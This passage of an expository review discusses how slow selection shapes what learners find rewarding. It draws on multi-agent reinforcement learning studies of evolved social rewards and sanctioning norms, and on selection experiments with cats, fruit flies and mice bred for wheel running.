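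McAvoy and colleagues compared two learning rules. A selfish learner adopts a new strategy if it raises the learner's own payoff. A fairness-minded learner usually adopts a new strategy if it raises the pair's total payoff, but the more unequal their payoffs are, the more often the learner looks for a strategy that reduces the gap instead. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6 per cent of runs. If at least one learner was fairness-minded, most pairs cooperated.

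Selection then favoured whichever rule earned more on average when players met at random. The result depended on how long they had to learn:

| Learning steps before selection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over |
| More than about 60 | Fairness-minded learning takes over |

The fairness-minded learner succeeds by learning to cooperate in a way that makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner, even though this sometimes lowers its own payoff. It needs to care about both the total payoff and fairness. Learners that cared only about the total ended up cooperating while selfish partners defected, and learners that cared only about fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.

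Changing anyone's incentives this way is harder in a group of five, because a player who stops cleaning in response to one lazy member also punishes the other three. Wang and colleagues' players could fine individuals, but a player who fines someone gives up some reward while everyone benefits, so fining creates a dilemma of its own. Their simulations may therefore have needed assortment because the groups were larger, rather than because two-speed models need it in general. McAvoy and colleagues also designed the fairness-minded rule themselves, so their model shows that the rule can beat selfishness, but not that selection would produce it.

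Wang and colleagues tested the idea against an experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Cooperating in every round earned people the most money whether the program was generous or exploitative. People cooperated about 31 per cent of the time at first. By the end, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the generous program but only 33 per cent with the exploitative one. The difference disappeared when people knew their opponent was a computer. This suggests that they cared about being treated fairly as well as about money, and hadn't just failed to learn what paid best.

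### Rewards based on shared genes

Wang and colleagues suggested studying kin selection, the evolution of help between relatives, as another route to social rewards. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built learners whose rewards depend on relatedness. Each learner has a string of simulated genes, and its reward is

r<sub>i</sub>\* = r<sub>i</sub> + Σ h<sub>ij</sub> r<sub>j</sub>

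The sum runs over the other players, and h<sub>ij</sub> is the share of genes that i and j have in common. Two players with genes 1111 and 1110 have h = 0.75. If cooperating lowers the first player's payoff by 1 and raises the second's by 2, it changes the first player's reward by −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, so the first player learns to cooperate. If they shared only a quarter of their genes, the change would be −0.5 and the first player would learn to defect.

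Biologists use Hamilton's rule to predict when help between relatives can evolve. In general, cooperation is rewarding if hb > c, where h is relatedness, b is the benefit and c is the cost. Rosseau and colleagues tested the rule with 64 learners, one for each possible string of six genes, where each gene had two variants. Learners could recognise each opponent but not see its genes. They learned to cooperate with close relatives and defect against others, and the dividing line matched Hamilton's rule. Without the added reward for relatives' payoffs, they all defected.

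In a second experiment, learners couldn't tell their opponents apart, but they were more likely to interact with members of their own community, who had identical genes. Cooperation was more common when fewer links crossed between communities. If links within a community were ten times as likely as links between communities, for example, a learner in this experiment's eight communities of eight would have about five identical neighbours and four from other communities. Its average similarity to these neighbours would be about 0.75, so cooperating with everyone would be rewarding if the benefit were more than about 1.34 times the cost.

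These experiments test only the fast process. Rosseau and colleagues wrote Hamilton's rule into the reward, so its appearance in behaviour shows that the learners learned correctly, not that selection would produce such a reward. They plan to add reproduction, mutation and scarce resources in a richer game. They name *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) as the closest earlier work. That paper also based rewards on shared genes, and it extended the idea of a team to a family with different degrees of cooperation. According to Rosseau and colleagues, its learners managed to survive and reproduce while the population changed in size.

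### Knowing what others receive, and who does the work

Wang and colleagues gave their players perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. People have to judge how well others are doing from what they can see, and others may hide their success or exaggerate their needs.

Mohamed and colleagues removed part of this advantage. Each of their players learns which events are rewarding to itself and uses this to estimate how rewarding the same events are to others. A player who has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 will estimate that it is also worth 1 to another player. In Cleanup, these players produced about as many apples as players who knew the others' true rewards, but in Harvest they produced fewer. They still had more information than people usually do, because during training they received all of the other players' observations and actions.

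There appears to be no published replication of Wang and colleagues' evolved rewards, so they are best treated as a demonstration from 2019. The basic problem has reappeared in later work, where Mohamed and colleagues' selfish learners also rarely cleaned. The evidence on Hughes and colleagues' hand-set rewards, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, is mixed. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, players with a strong sense of guilt stopped eating altogether, so only a weak version of guilt was usable. In their seven-player version of Harvest, inequity-averse groups finished with an average payoff of −1,935 because players either fined one another or almost stopped harvesting. These results show that the hand-set rewards are sensitive to details of the game and learning algorithm. They don't show that the original findings were wrong, because both the games and the algorithms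 differed from the originals.

A group can also earn a high total payoff while dividing the work very unequally. In Mohamed and colleagues' five-player Cleanup, the most productive groups, whose players had a simple concern for others' payoffs, produced 1,530 apples. But the two poorest players did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Selection on the group's total payoff, as in Wang and colleagues' shared arrangement, doesn't penalise such inequality. Even when Wang and colleagues' Cleanup groups did well, their payoffs were less equal than in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse players, who estimated others' rewards and future prospects, produced about 12 per cent fewer apples than the most productive groups, but each player ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

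## Evolved sanctioning norms in Yaman and colleagues' model

The players in Wang and colleagues' simulations cleaned because their evolved rewards made them care about what others received. A group can also get its cleaning done by rewarding the cleaners. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023) simulated groups whose members care only about their own reward, while selection acts on the rules about who rewards whom.

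As with the irrigation channel, self-interested learners leave necessary but unrewarded roles empty. In one simulated settlement, the unrewarded roles are cleaner and soldier, while hunters and foragers bring in food. A sanctioning norm is a shared rule about who rewards or punishes whom and by how much. It can fill the empty roles by transferring some of the hunters' food to the learners who take those roles.

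### Learning a role

Each group has 100 people on a ten-by-ten grid. Opposite edges join, so everybody has eight neighbours. At every step, which stands for something like a week or a month, each person chooses a role. People keep a value Q for each role, which is their estimate of what it pays, and usually choose the role with the highest value. Occasionally they try another at random. They then update the value of the role they took:

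new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, usually 0.1. Someone who values hunting at 4 and then receives 6 from it raises the value to 4.2.

Before people update their values, neighbours exchange payments. The norm is a table with one entry for each ordered pair of roles, so four roles give 16 entries. A positive entry means a person in the first role gives that amount to each neighbour in the second, and a negative entry means they take it. These transfers are zero-sum. People can give only if they have enough, and nobody's reward can fall below zero.

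### Searching for a norm

The slow process looks for a better table by trial and error:

1. Start with random amounts between −6 and 6.
2. Make a new version by changing some amounts, adding a rule or deleting one.
3. Let a group learn its roles under the new norm, and repeat this several times to average out luck.
4. Keep the new norm if its fitness is higher than the old one's. Otherwise, keep the old one.

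The search also drops any rule that nobody uses. The fitness of a norm S is

F(S) = R − λn

where R is the average payoff per person, n is the number of rules and λ is the penalty for each rule. Yaman and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that children and immigrants learn simple norms more easily, and that complicated norms may be costly to run. In the main simulations, λ is 0.2. The printed formula for R adds up payoffs over many steps, but the reported values are clearly per step. If the fitness formula uses them in that form, an extra rule survives only if it raises the average payoff by more than 0.2, about 3 per cent of what a successful hunter earns.

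The pseudocode in Yaman and colleagues' preprint differs from this description in two places, and both look like misprints. It lets people give an amount only if that amount is at least as large as their whole reward, but in the preprint's text and the published article, people can give no more than they have. It also penalizes a new norm for the number of rules in the old one, whereas the fitness formula penalizes each norm for its own rules.

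### Two games and five kinds of group

In the settlement game, people can be hunters, foragers, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting has a payoff of 6, higher than foraging, but it needs at least five hunters in the same neighbourhood. Waste builds up on each square until it reaches a limit, and its level d reduces a person's payoff from r to max(0, r − d). A cleaner stops waste from building up in their neighbourhood. Attacks reduce a person's payoff to zero unless a soldier is nearby.

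In the pasture game, people can be greedy herders, considerate herders or workers. Greedy herders take more grass at once. Workers earn nothing but can speed up the growth of grass on their own square. The amount of grass D grows according to

dD/dt = (c + w)(1 − D/K)D

where c is the natural growth rate, w is the extra growth from a worker and K is the most grass a square can hold. When D reaches zero, the grass never grows back during that lifetime.

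Yaman and colleagues ran the search 30 times in each of five environments per game. They compared the resulting groups with four others:

| Group | What people learn to increase | Rank by average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Roles optimised directly | Nothing, because a search assigns everyone a fixed role | Highest |
| Evolved sanctioning norm | Their own payoff after transfers | Second |
| Mixed | Half their own payoff, half their neighbours' average | Between sanctioning and selfish |
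| Altruist | Their neighbours' average payoff | Between sanctioning and selfish |
| Selfish | Their own payoff | Lowest |

Nobody in the directly optimised group loses time trying out roles, so its performance sets an upper limit on what learners could achieve. In the settlement, selfish learners all became foragers. In the pasture, they became greedy herders and quickly destroyed the grass.

The comparison with altruists is less fair. The search adapted the norm to each environment, but the altruists' weight on their neighbours' payoffs was always a half or one. Altruists also had a harder learning problem, because the average payoff of their eight neighbours changed as those neighbours switched roles, regardless of what the altruist chose. The result therefore shows that an evolved norm can beat a fixed altruistic reward, but an evolved altruistic reward might have done better.

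### Which norms evolved

With the penalty, separate runs in the settlement game reached similar norms:

| Limit on waste | Chance of attack | Roles that people learned | Average number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Hunter | 1 | Foragers give hunters 2.21 |
| 6 | 0 | Hunter, cleaner | About 2.5 | Hunters give cleaners 0.60 and take 1.45 from foragers |
| 0 | 1 | Hunter, soldier | About 2.5 | Hunters give soldiers 0.24 and take 1.76 from foragers |
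| 3.2 | 0.5 | Hunter, cleaner, soldier | About 3 | Hunters give cleaners 0.57 and soldiers 0.42, and take 2.28 from foragers |
| 6 | 1 | Hunter, cleaner, soldier | About 3.5 | A combination of the rules above |

Without the penalty, norms had about eight rules in the easiest environment and more in the others, but average payoffs in the settlement were no higher. Many different tables can lead people to the same roles, and without the penalty, selection does not favor one over another.

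The rule about foragers helps people start hunting. Suppose everyone forages but tries one of the four roles at random on one step in ten. The chance is then about one in a million that five or more of the nine people in a three-by-three block hunt on the same step. But if hunters take 1.45 from each forager, a lone hunter with eight foraging neighbours can receive up to 11.6 without catching anything. These transfers end once everybody hunts, because there are no foragers left to take from. Income from foragers can't be the whole explanation, because transfers as small as 0.03 were enough in some runs of the easiest environment, and eight of those total only 0.24.

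### One norm worked through

The norm in the second row of the table contains the rule "Hunter ought to encourage Cleaner by 0.60". The payoffs below show how it keeps people in both roles:

| Person | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner with eight hunting neighbours | Keep cleaning | 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 |
| The same cleaner | Hunt, once waste reaches its limit | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Hunter with one cleaner and seven hunters nearby | Keep hunting | 6 − 0.60 = 5.4 |
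| The same hunter | Clean as well | 7 × 0.60 = 4.2 |

The cleaner earns less than the hunters but still does better by cleaning than by hunting, as long as no other cleaner is nearby. The hunters have no reason to become a second cleaner. Everyone follows the same norm and wants the same thing, but they settle into different roles because their neighbours differ.

If the payment to cleaners is too small, they will often be tempted to leave and hunt, because hunting stays good until waste builds up. If each hunter pays more than 0.75, a hunter who already has a cleaner nearby can earn more by cleaning too, and the group ends up with more cleaners than it needs. A cleaner with eight hunting neighbours and a hunter with one cleaner nearby earn the same when the payment is 0.67. In the ten norms that Yaman and colleagues list for this environment, hunters gave cleaners between 0.57 and 0.63,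 or cleaners took between 0.61 and 0.64 from hunters, all just below 0.67.

Soldiers received less. When attacks came at every step, hunters gave each soldier between 0.24 and 0.34, or soldiers took between 0.19 and 0.30 from each hunter. One likely reason is that a soldier who leaves to hunt loses everything at the next attack, so a smaller amount is enough to keep them as soldiers.

The payments don't directly change the group's average payoff, which depends only on who does what. Each cleaner protects at most nine squares, so a settlement of 100 needs at least 12 cleaners. The other 88 people can earn 6 each by hunting, so the average can't exceed 5.28. Without any cleaners, the average is zero.

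### Where the search failed

The pasture was a harder case. In one environment, most runs produced a pair of rules under which greedy herders give to considerate ones, and considerate herders give to each other. Among considerate herders, each gives as much as they receive. One who became greedy would stop receiving but still have to give.

In two other pasture environments, only 4 and 7 of the 30 runs with the penalty found a norm that kept the grass growing. Yaman and colleagues report that the successful runs did about as well as those without the penalty, but this comparison leaves out most of the runs with it.

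The search method may explain the failures. The successful norms in these environments had between three and six rules. If several rules are useful only in combination, a search that keeps only improvements will delete each one before the others appear, because deleting it avoids a 0.2 penalty. The search can end up with no rules even though a good norm exists. A penalty that makes norms easier to pass on may therefore also hinder their discovery.

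The article may have the settings for two of these environments the wrong way round. As described, grass in one environment grew naturally and workers had no effect on it. Yaman and colleagues suggest that people became workers there anyway because a worker keeps a herder off the square, but all four successful norms rewarded workers. In the other environment, only workers were supposed to make grass grow, yet the successful norms mostly produced herders, who could not have sustained the grass.

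### Does a norm form preferences?

Yaman and colleagues describe norms as changing the game so that taking the necessary roles becomes profitable, while people still want only their own reward. By Bowles's test, the cleaner therefore has a new incentive rather than a new preference. Suppose a cleaner who values the role at 4.8 moves to a settlement where nobody rewards cleaning. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value falls by a tenth each time they clean, reaching about 2.3 after seven cleanings. They will stop as soon as another role looks better, whereas someone who had come to care about cleanliness would carry on for longer.

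On a weaker definition of preference, the cleaner has one, because they rank cleaning above hunting where they live. But they learned this ranking, as the forager learned to like berries, and the norm doesn't explain why people want food.

An inherited taste for cleaning could also lead people to clean, but it would be harder to adjust to local needs. A person who enjoys cleaning enjoys it just as much however many others are cleaning. Under the evolved norm, a cleaner's payment falls from 4.8 to 2.4 if four of their eight neighbours also become cleaners, which helps keep too many people from taking the role. With a taste, though, nobody needs to pay cleaners or watch what others do.

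Norms may eventually produce such tastes. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how people can come to attach moral feelings to behaviour that has little effect on anyone's welfare, such as using the right hand. Yaman and colleagues' learners cannot develop such feelings, so the model can explain necessary but unrewarding work but not a sense of duty.

### A full lifetime for every norm

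The search compares norms only after people have had time to learn under them. This design separates the timescales of learning and selection, which avoids the problem that Roca and colleagues found when selection follows only a few encounters. The search also starts each new norm with fully stocked pastures and people who have no habits from the previous norm.

Such careful testing would be very slow in real groups. If a step lasts a month and people need 100 steps to learn their roles, one trial takes more than eight years and a thousand trials take more than 8,000. Many groups could try different norms at the same time and copy the best, but the model doesn't include other groups.

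The best norm also depends on how fast agents learn. Yaman and colleagues evolved norms for a learning rate of 0.1, then tested them on slower and faster learners. At a rate of 0.01, agents usually reached similar results but took longer. At 0.5, they usually did worse, perhaps because they settled on a poor set of roles before exploring enough. Norms evolved for these fast learners worked about as well as the original norms did at 0.1. A group might need new norms if its members began to learn at a different rate, just as the optimal reward in Singh and colleagues' work depends on the learner.

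### Compulsory sanctioning

Nobody in the model can refuse to apply the norm. A hunter who refused would keep 6 instead of 5.4, while the cleaner's income would fall only from 4.8 to 4.2. The cleaner would probably keep cleaning, so each hunter would have a reason to let the others pay. If all the hunters stopped paying, the cleaner would earn nothing. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which people benefit from a system of rewards and punishments but leave others to maintain it.

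Yaman and colleagues assume that a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms, solves this problem. They cite laboratory and ethnographic evidence that metanorms exist, including an experiment in which preschool children valued people who punished non-cooperators. This evidence supports the assumption but doesn't show how a metanorm would evolve alongside the norm. The model also doesn't explain why people accept a loss to punish free riders, because its learners have no choice about punishing.

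In this model, a hunter who punishes a forager keeps what the forager loses, so punishing benefits the punisher, unlike in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, which partly inspired the model. The norms in which cleaners take food from hunters therefore don't have to force cleaners to collect it, but they do depend on hunters giving it up without resisting, which the model also assumes.

Some groups may divide their work without any rules about roles. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* models animal groups in which identical individuals alternate between foraging and other tasks. When foragers share their food, the individuals they feed no longer need to forage, and the group gradually divides into specialists. However, these animals do the other tasks even without reward. Yaman and colleagues' learners would eat the shared food and then choose whichever role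 brought the most reward.

### The dispute over cultural group selection

Yaman and colleagues interpret the slow process as cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them do well. They acknowledge that this requires selection between groups to outweigh selection within them, which depends on conditions such as enough separation between groups. Their simulation contains only one group at a time, so it can't test whether those conditions hold.

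A short calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose people can choose whether to follow the norm of paying cleaners, and others copy them in proportion to

w = constant + bP − cp

Here p is 1 for a person who pays and 0 for one who doesn't, P is the share of payers in the person's group, b is the benefit of living among payers and c is the cost of paying. Let F be the fraction of all the variation in p that lies between groups. If groups are the same size, the share of payers in the whole population rises when

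bF > c

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with F in place of relatedness. In the worked norm, paying costs about 0.6, and the average payoff is at most about 5.3 when everyone pays and zero when nobody does. If the benefit rises steadily with the share of payers, b is about 5.9, so F must exceed about 0.1 to meet the condition. In Yaman and colleagues' model, everyone in a group follows the same norm, so F is effectively 1.

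Supporters of cultural group selection argue that culture can keep F high. Newcomers often adopt local customs, and people who break those customs face punishment, so neighbouring groups can remain different even when people move between them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, useful or not. Many norms could then be stable within a group, and competition between groups would help determine which spread. Yaman and colleagues also cite Richerson and colleagues' review of the evidence and research by Timothy Waring and James Acheson on lobster-fishing territories in Maine.

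Critics object that selection within groups is usually faster than selection between them. People can copy a successful neighbour within weeks, while groups rarely collapse or replace one another. A hunter who quietly stops paying does better than the rest and attracts imitators long before the settlement suffers. Supporters reply that this advantage disappears if others punish the hunter, and that norms can spread between groups through imitation and migration without any group dying out. Their reply works only if someone has a reason to punish, a problem the model avoids by making sanctioning compulsory.

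Another objection is that useful norms may arise without competition between groups. People can discuss a rule, try it and keep it because they benefit from it themselves. The search procedure fits this account at least as well, since one group tries a change and keeps it if average payoffs rise. Supporters of group competition can answer that the origin of a rule matters less than why it lasts and spreads, and that people often can't tell which of their customs are responsible for their success. But Yaman and colleagues' results don't support either account over the other, because both would produce the same sequence of norms.

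Yaman and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues for support, saying that the earlier work showed altruistic rewards need group selection to evolve. This overstates the result, because the cooperative rewards in that work evolved just as well under selection on individual payoffs when cooperative players met each other often enough.

Group selection and agreement make different predictions when a norm raises the group's average but harms some of its members. In the environment with constant attacks, a soldier who receives 0.27 from each of eight hunters earns about 2.2, while a hunter with one soldier nearby keeps about 5.7. This gap doesn't affect selection on average payoffs. If people had to agree to a norm, soldiers could demand up to 0.67 from each hunter, the amount at which both would earn the same. So historical evidence that groups with poorly paid soldiers outcompeted their neighbours,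 even though the soldiers had the power to demand more, would favour group selection over agreement.

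## Selection experiments on animals

Simulations show how selection could change rewards, and breeding experiments can test whether it does so in animals. An experimenter chooses which animals breed in each of many generations, then tests whether their descendants find different things rewarding and whether these new rewards guide their learning.

A selection experiment needs several separate lines of animals, because any small breeding population changes by chance. With four selected and four unselected lines, chance alone would put all the selected lines above all the unselected ones only once in 70 experiments.

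Even a clear difference between lines can have several causes. Suppose an experimenter breeds foragers for eating sweet plants, and their descendants eat more of them than other foragers do. Selection could have changed any of four things:

| What changed | Why the foragers eat more sweet plants | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The senses | They can taste sweetness that others miss | See whether they can tell sweet food from plain food |
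| The ability to learn particular associations | They quickly link sweetness with a plant's colour | Compare how fast they learn about different cues |
| The general rate of learning | They learn everything faster | Give them an unrelated task |
| The reward | Sweetness is worth more to them | See how hard they work for it, or what they give up to get it |

Only a change in what an animal finds rewarding directly confirms a two-speed model of preferences. Selection can also change behaviour in other ways, without changing what the animal wants.

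Faster learning is easy to mistake for a stronger reward. Under the learning rule in Yaman and colleagues' simulations, an action whose value starts at zero reaches 2.6 after ten tries if the learning rate α is 0.1 and the reward r is 4. Either doubling α or increasing r to 5.5 raises this to 3.6. The two changes can be told apart only after many more tries, when the value levels off at 4 with the faster learning and at 5.5 with the larger reward.

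### Cats and sugar

Unlike most mammals, cats are indifferent to sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to a broken gene. In other mammals, two proteins join to form the receptor for sweetness. Cats appear to make only one of them. The gene for the other, *Tas1r2*, is missing 247 DNA letters, which garbles the rest of its instructions and cuts them short. Li and colleagues found no sign of this gene's RNA or protein in cats' taste buds. Six other cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same deletion.

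Cats' indifference to sugar comes from a change in their senses. Their taste nerves respond to salty, sour and bitter substances and to amino acids, but not to sucrose. According to *Cats and Carbohydrates*, cats offered both sugar water and plain water can't tell them apart. A cat's brain might still treat sweetness as rewarding if the tongue could detect it, but the cat's behaviour can't show whether it would.

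Cats may also have lost the taste for sugar without selection against it. Li and colleagues couldn't determine whether the gene broke before or after the ancestors of cats stopped eating plants. The gene has several further mutations, which suggests that selection no longer keeps it intact. The taste for sugar may have stopped affecting cats' survival or reproduction, like the tastes for minor foods that drifted in simulations.

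*Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* reports that several other meat-eating species lost the same gene independently, which supports a link with diet. But diet can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian otter and the ferret also eat meat and still have an intact copy, according to *A Matter of Taste*.

A change in the senses might also create a preference. Birds lack *Tas1r2*, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar and detect its sugar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids. If that receptor's signal was already attractive, hummingbirds could have come to like sugar without any change in what their brains treat as rewarding.

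### What fruit flies learn easily

Rats quickly learn to associate sickness with a new flavour, but are slow to associate it with a light or a sound. The pattern is reversed for electric shocks. Biologists call this prepared learning, and the usual explanation is that food is much more likely to cause sickness in nature than a light or a sound.

Species that all want food can differ greatly in what they readily learn about it. The blog post *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) describes a flower-feeding bat that can learn the location of food in one visit. These bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85 per cent of the time between two shapes, one of which always meant food. An insect-eating bat, by contrast, slid by accident into a round bowl of mealworms and afterwards kept searching that bowl, even when it was empty and a square bowl nearby was full.

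*Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) tested the idea of prepared learning by controlling which cues were reliable over 40 generations of fruit flies. Dunlap called earlier explanations of prepared learning "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning that they were made after the fact (University of Missouri–St. Louis, 2014).

The flies chose between two places to lay their eggs, which differed in both colour and smell. Beforehand, they could learn which colour and smell went with quinine, a bitter substance that marked the place where eggs would not survive. According to *“Prepared learning” in bats*, there were four treatments with ten populations in each:

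- Colour always indicated the bad place, and odour was half as reliable.
- Odour always indicated the bad place, and colour was half as reliable.
- Both cues were reliable.
- Both cues were unreliable.

Suppose odour always indicates the safe place and colour does so half the time. A fly that learns only from odour will always choose the safe place, and one that learns only from colour will choose it half the time. A fly that learns equally from both chooses correctly when the two cues agree and guesses when they don't, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. Selection should therefore favour learning from odour and ignoring colour.

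When only odour was reliable, later generations of flies became better at learning to link odour with quinine and worse at learning to link colour with it. Learning in the other treatments also matched the reliability of the cues. The review *Origins of Knowledge* concludes that the reliability of past associations shaped what the flies could learn.

Neither a faster general rate of learning nor a stronger dislike of quinine can explain this result, because either would have improved learning about colour as well. Sharper smell and poorer colour vision could explain it, unless the flies could still tell the colours apart as well as before. The experiment therefore shows that slow selection can shape fast learning, but it doesn't show that selection changed what the flies wanted.

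Selection can also improve learning more broadly. Mery, Pont and colleagues took flies from lines that differed in how well they learned and tested them on a new task, in which an odour came with a mechanical shock. This kind of test helps to show whether selection improved learning in general or only for the original problem. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, treats both the speed of learning and the readiness to learn particular things as traits that selection can adjust, but it doesn't include a selection experiment that separates them from reward.

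Other flies have evolved a preference for where to lay their eggs. Lee (2022), in *The Effects of Overshadowing in Drosophila melanogaster with Experimentally Evolved Preference*, tested how such flies learned to avoid a bad taste when two cues appeared together. The more noticeable cue can reduce learning about the other, an effect called overshadowing. The flies' inherited preference affected what they later learned, which is closer to a two-speed model. But Lee also found evidence that orange, one of the cues, had become more noticeable to the flies, so evolution may have changed what they notice rather than what they find rewarding.

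A research group that studies prepared learning in this way says on its page *experimental evolution of cognition* that it lost its evolved populations when laboratories closed during the pandemic. Some follow-up tests are therefore no longer possible, but the group plans to start new populations.

### Mice bred for running

The best-known candidate for an evolved change in reward comes from mice that Theodore Garland and his colleagues have bred for wheel running. Ordinary rodents already find running rewarding. They return to places where they have had a wheel and press levers to use one. In *Running and responding reinforced by the opportunity to run*, Belke (1997) found that rats would press levers for runs of 30 seconds to two minutes.

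Garland's group began with 112 male and 112 female mice, bred them at random for two generations, and divided their descendants into eight lines. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes the procedure:

1. Each young adult lives with a running wheel for six days.
2. The researchers count how many times it turns the wheel on days five and six. By then, any fear of a new object should have faded.
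3. In four selected lines, the male and female that run the most in each of ten families become parents.
4. In four control lines, the researchers choose a male and a female from each family without considering how much they run.
5. Brothers and sisters never mate with each other.

Choosing parents from every family limits inbreeding. Selection has continued for more than 80 generations, with a break in generations 32 to 35, when the colony moved from Wisconsin to California.

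Running in the selected lines increased for about 16 generations, until these mice ran about 2.7 times as far as the controls. Gomes (2009) reports that the difference then stayed roughly the same despite continued selection. In generation 41, selected females ran about 14 kilometres on the sixth day (12,708 turns of a wheel 1.12 metres around), compared with 4.7 kilometres (4,223 turns) for controls. The selected mice run farther mainly by running faster, not by spending more time in the wheel.

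The limit may exist because the best runners have fewer offspring or shorter lives. But Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, found neither disadvantage when mice lived in breeding pairs over the long term.

Selection in this experiment acts on wheel turns, so it favours anything that increases them. McAleer, Girard and colleagues list three possibilities in *Motivation of House Mice Artificially Selected for High Wheel Running*: the selected mice may want to run more, be physically better at running, or both. The selected mice do have larger hearts for their size, and they last longer on a treadmill that forces them to run. Physical ability is therefore a fifth explanation, in addition to the four in the table, so the increase in running doesn't by itself show that running became more rewarding.

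### Drugs and dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps the brain respond to rewards. Drugs that affect it don't work in the same way on selected and control mice, as Belke and Garland (2007), in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer*, explain in a summary of earlier experiments:

| Type of drug | Selected mice | Control mice |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the removal of dopamine (cocaine, Ritalin, GBR 12909) | Ran less | Ran the same or more |
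| Imitates dopamine (apomorphine) | Ran less, but only at a higher dose than controls | Ran less |
| Blocks D1 dopamine receptors (SCH 23390) | Ran less, but only at a higher dose than controls | Ran less |
| Acts on serotonin (fluoxetine) or blocks opioids (naloxone, naltrexone) | Same effect as in controls | Same effect as in selected mice |

The selected mice therefore seem to differ in their dopamine system, not in how they react to drugs generally. When researchers removed the wheels after six days of running, activity also increased in the mice's brain regions involved in responses to food and addictive drugs. The researchers suggested that selection might have made the mice addicted to running.

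But dopamine also affects movement and learning, so these differences don't show that the reward itself changed. The evidence about D1 receptors is also inconsistent. *Regulation of Voluntary Physical Activity Behavior* describes studies in which drugs that activate or block these receptors reduced running in highly active mice and had no effect on less active ones. In the table, by contrast, the selected mice need a higher dose of the blocker. Differences between the mice in these studies might explain the conflict.

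### Pressing a lever to run

If selection made running more rewarding, the selected mice should work harder for it. In a preliminary experiment, Belke and Garland tried to teach mice to press a lever that released a wheel for 60 seconds. They succeeded with 13 of 16 control mice but only about 3 of 15 selected mice.

There were two possible reasons. The selected mice might have been poor at learning to connect a press with its result, or they might not have cared about a minute of running. Belke and Garland therefore varied the length of the run. A mouse could earn up to 20 runs per session, and in the sessions with short runs it had an hour to do so. Each run took one press, except in the first set of short-run sessions, when the 16 mice that did well soon had to press an average of three times per run.

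| Length of each run | Measure of success | Control mice | Selected mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Earned all 20 runs in each of the last five sessions | 11 of 16 | 1 of 15 |
| 30 minutes | Earned all 20 runs in the last session | 15 of 16 | 12 of 15 |
| 90 seconds again | Earned all 20 runs in the last session | 15 of 16 | 2 of 15 |

Most of the selected mice could clearly learn to press the lever, because they did so when it earned them half an hour of running. When the runs became short again, they didn't stop immediately. Excluding one mouse that only circled in the wheel, they averaged 13.9 runs in the first session and 5.7 in the last, as if they were gradually learning that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

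This is good evidence that selection changed the reward, but not in the way the researchers expected. A short run was worth less to the selected mice than to the controls. Even with half-hour runs, the selected mice that finished the session typically waited about three minutes before pressing again, while controls waited about 37 seconds. The two groups ran about the same distance in these sessions, roughly 6,000 turns in ten hours. None of these results shows that the selected mice valued running more than ordinary mice did.

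Belke and Garland suggest that selection changed how the value of a run depends on its length. They use an equation by the psychologist Peter Killeen:

v = c(1 − e<sup>−λd</sup>)

Here d is the length of the run, c is the most that running can be worth, and λ controls how quickly value builds up. Suppose c is 1 for all mice, but λ is 1 per minute for controls and 0.05 for selected mice:

| Length of run | Value to controls | Value to selected mice |
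|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 30 minutes | 1.00 | 0.78 |

If a mouse presses only when a run is worth more than 0.5, the controls will press for either length and the selected mice only for the longer one. The lower value of 0.78 would also fit the selected mice's longer pauses. But a whole day of running would then be worth the same to both groups, so the selected mice would also need a higher c or a body better suited to running to explain why they run nearly three times as far.

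A reward that builds up slowly makes sense because the researchers chose parents by how much they ran over two whole days, so a mouse gained nothing from enjoying the first minute. Belke and Garland propose a possible trade-off between finding brief and prolonged activity rewarding. They suggested this only after seeing the results, and breeding mice for running in short bursts would test it better.

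The experiment also has some weaknesses. Belke and Garland didn't measure how often the mice pressed a lever that did nothing. Sessions with half-hour runs had no time limit and took place every four days, while sessions with short runs lasted at most an hour and took place daily. Belke and Garland think the time limit is unlikely to explain the results, since several selected mice earned all 20 short runs within an hour just after the sessions with half-hour runs. Their statistical tests of lever pressing treat the mice as independent, although the mice came from only eight lines.

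A general problem with learning isn't completely ruled out either. In another experiment, selected mice that had lived with a wheel for several weeks were worse than controls at learning their way around a water maze. Such a problem could have slowed the selected mice's training, but it wouldn't explain why they stopped pressing when the runs became shorter.

### Running against sweet drinks

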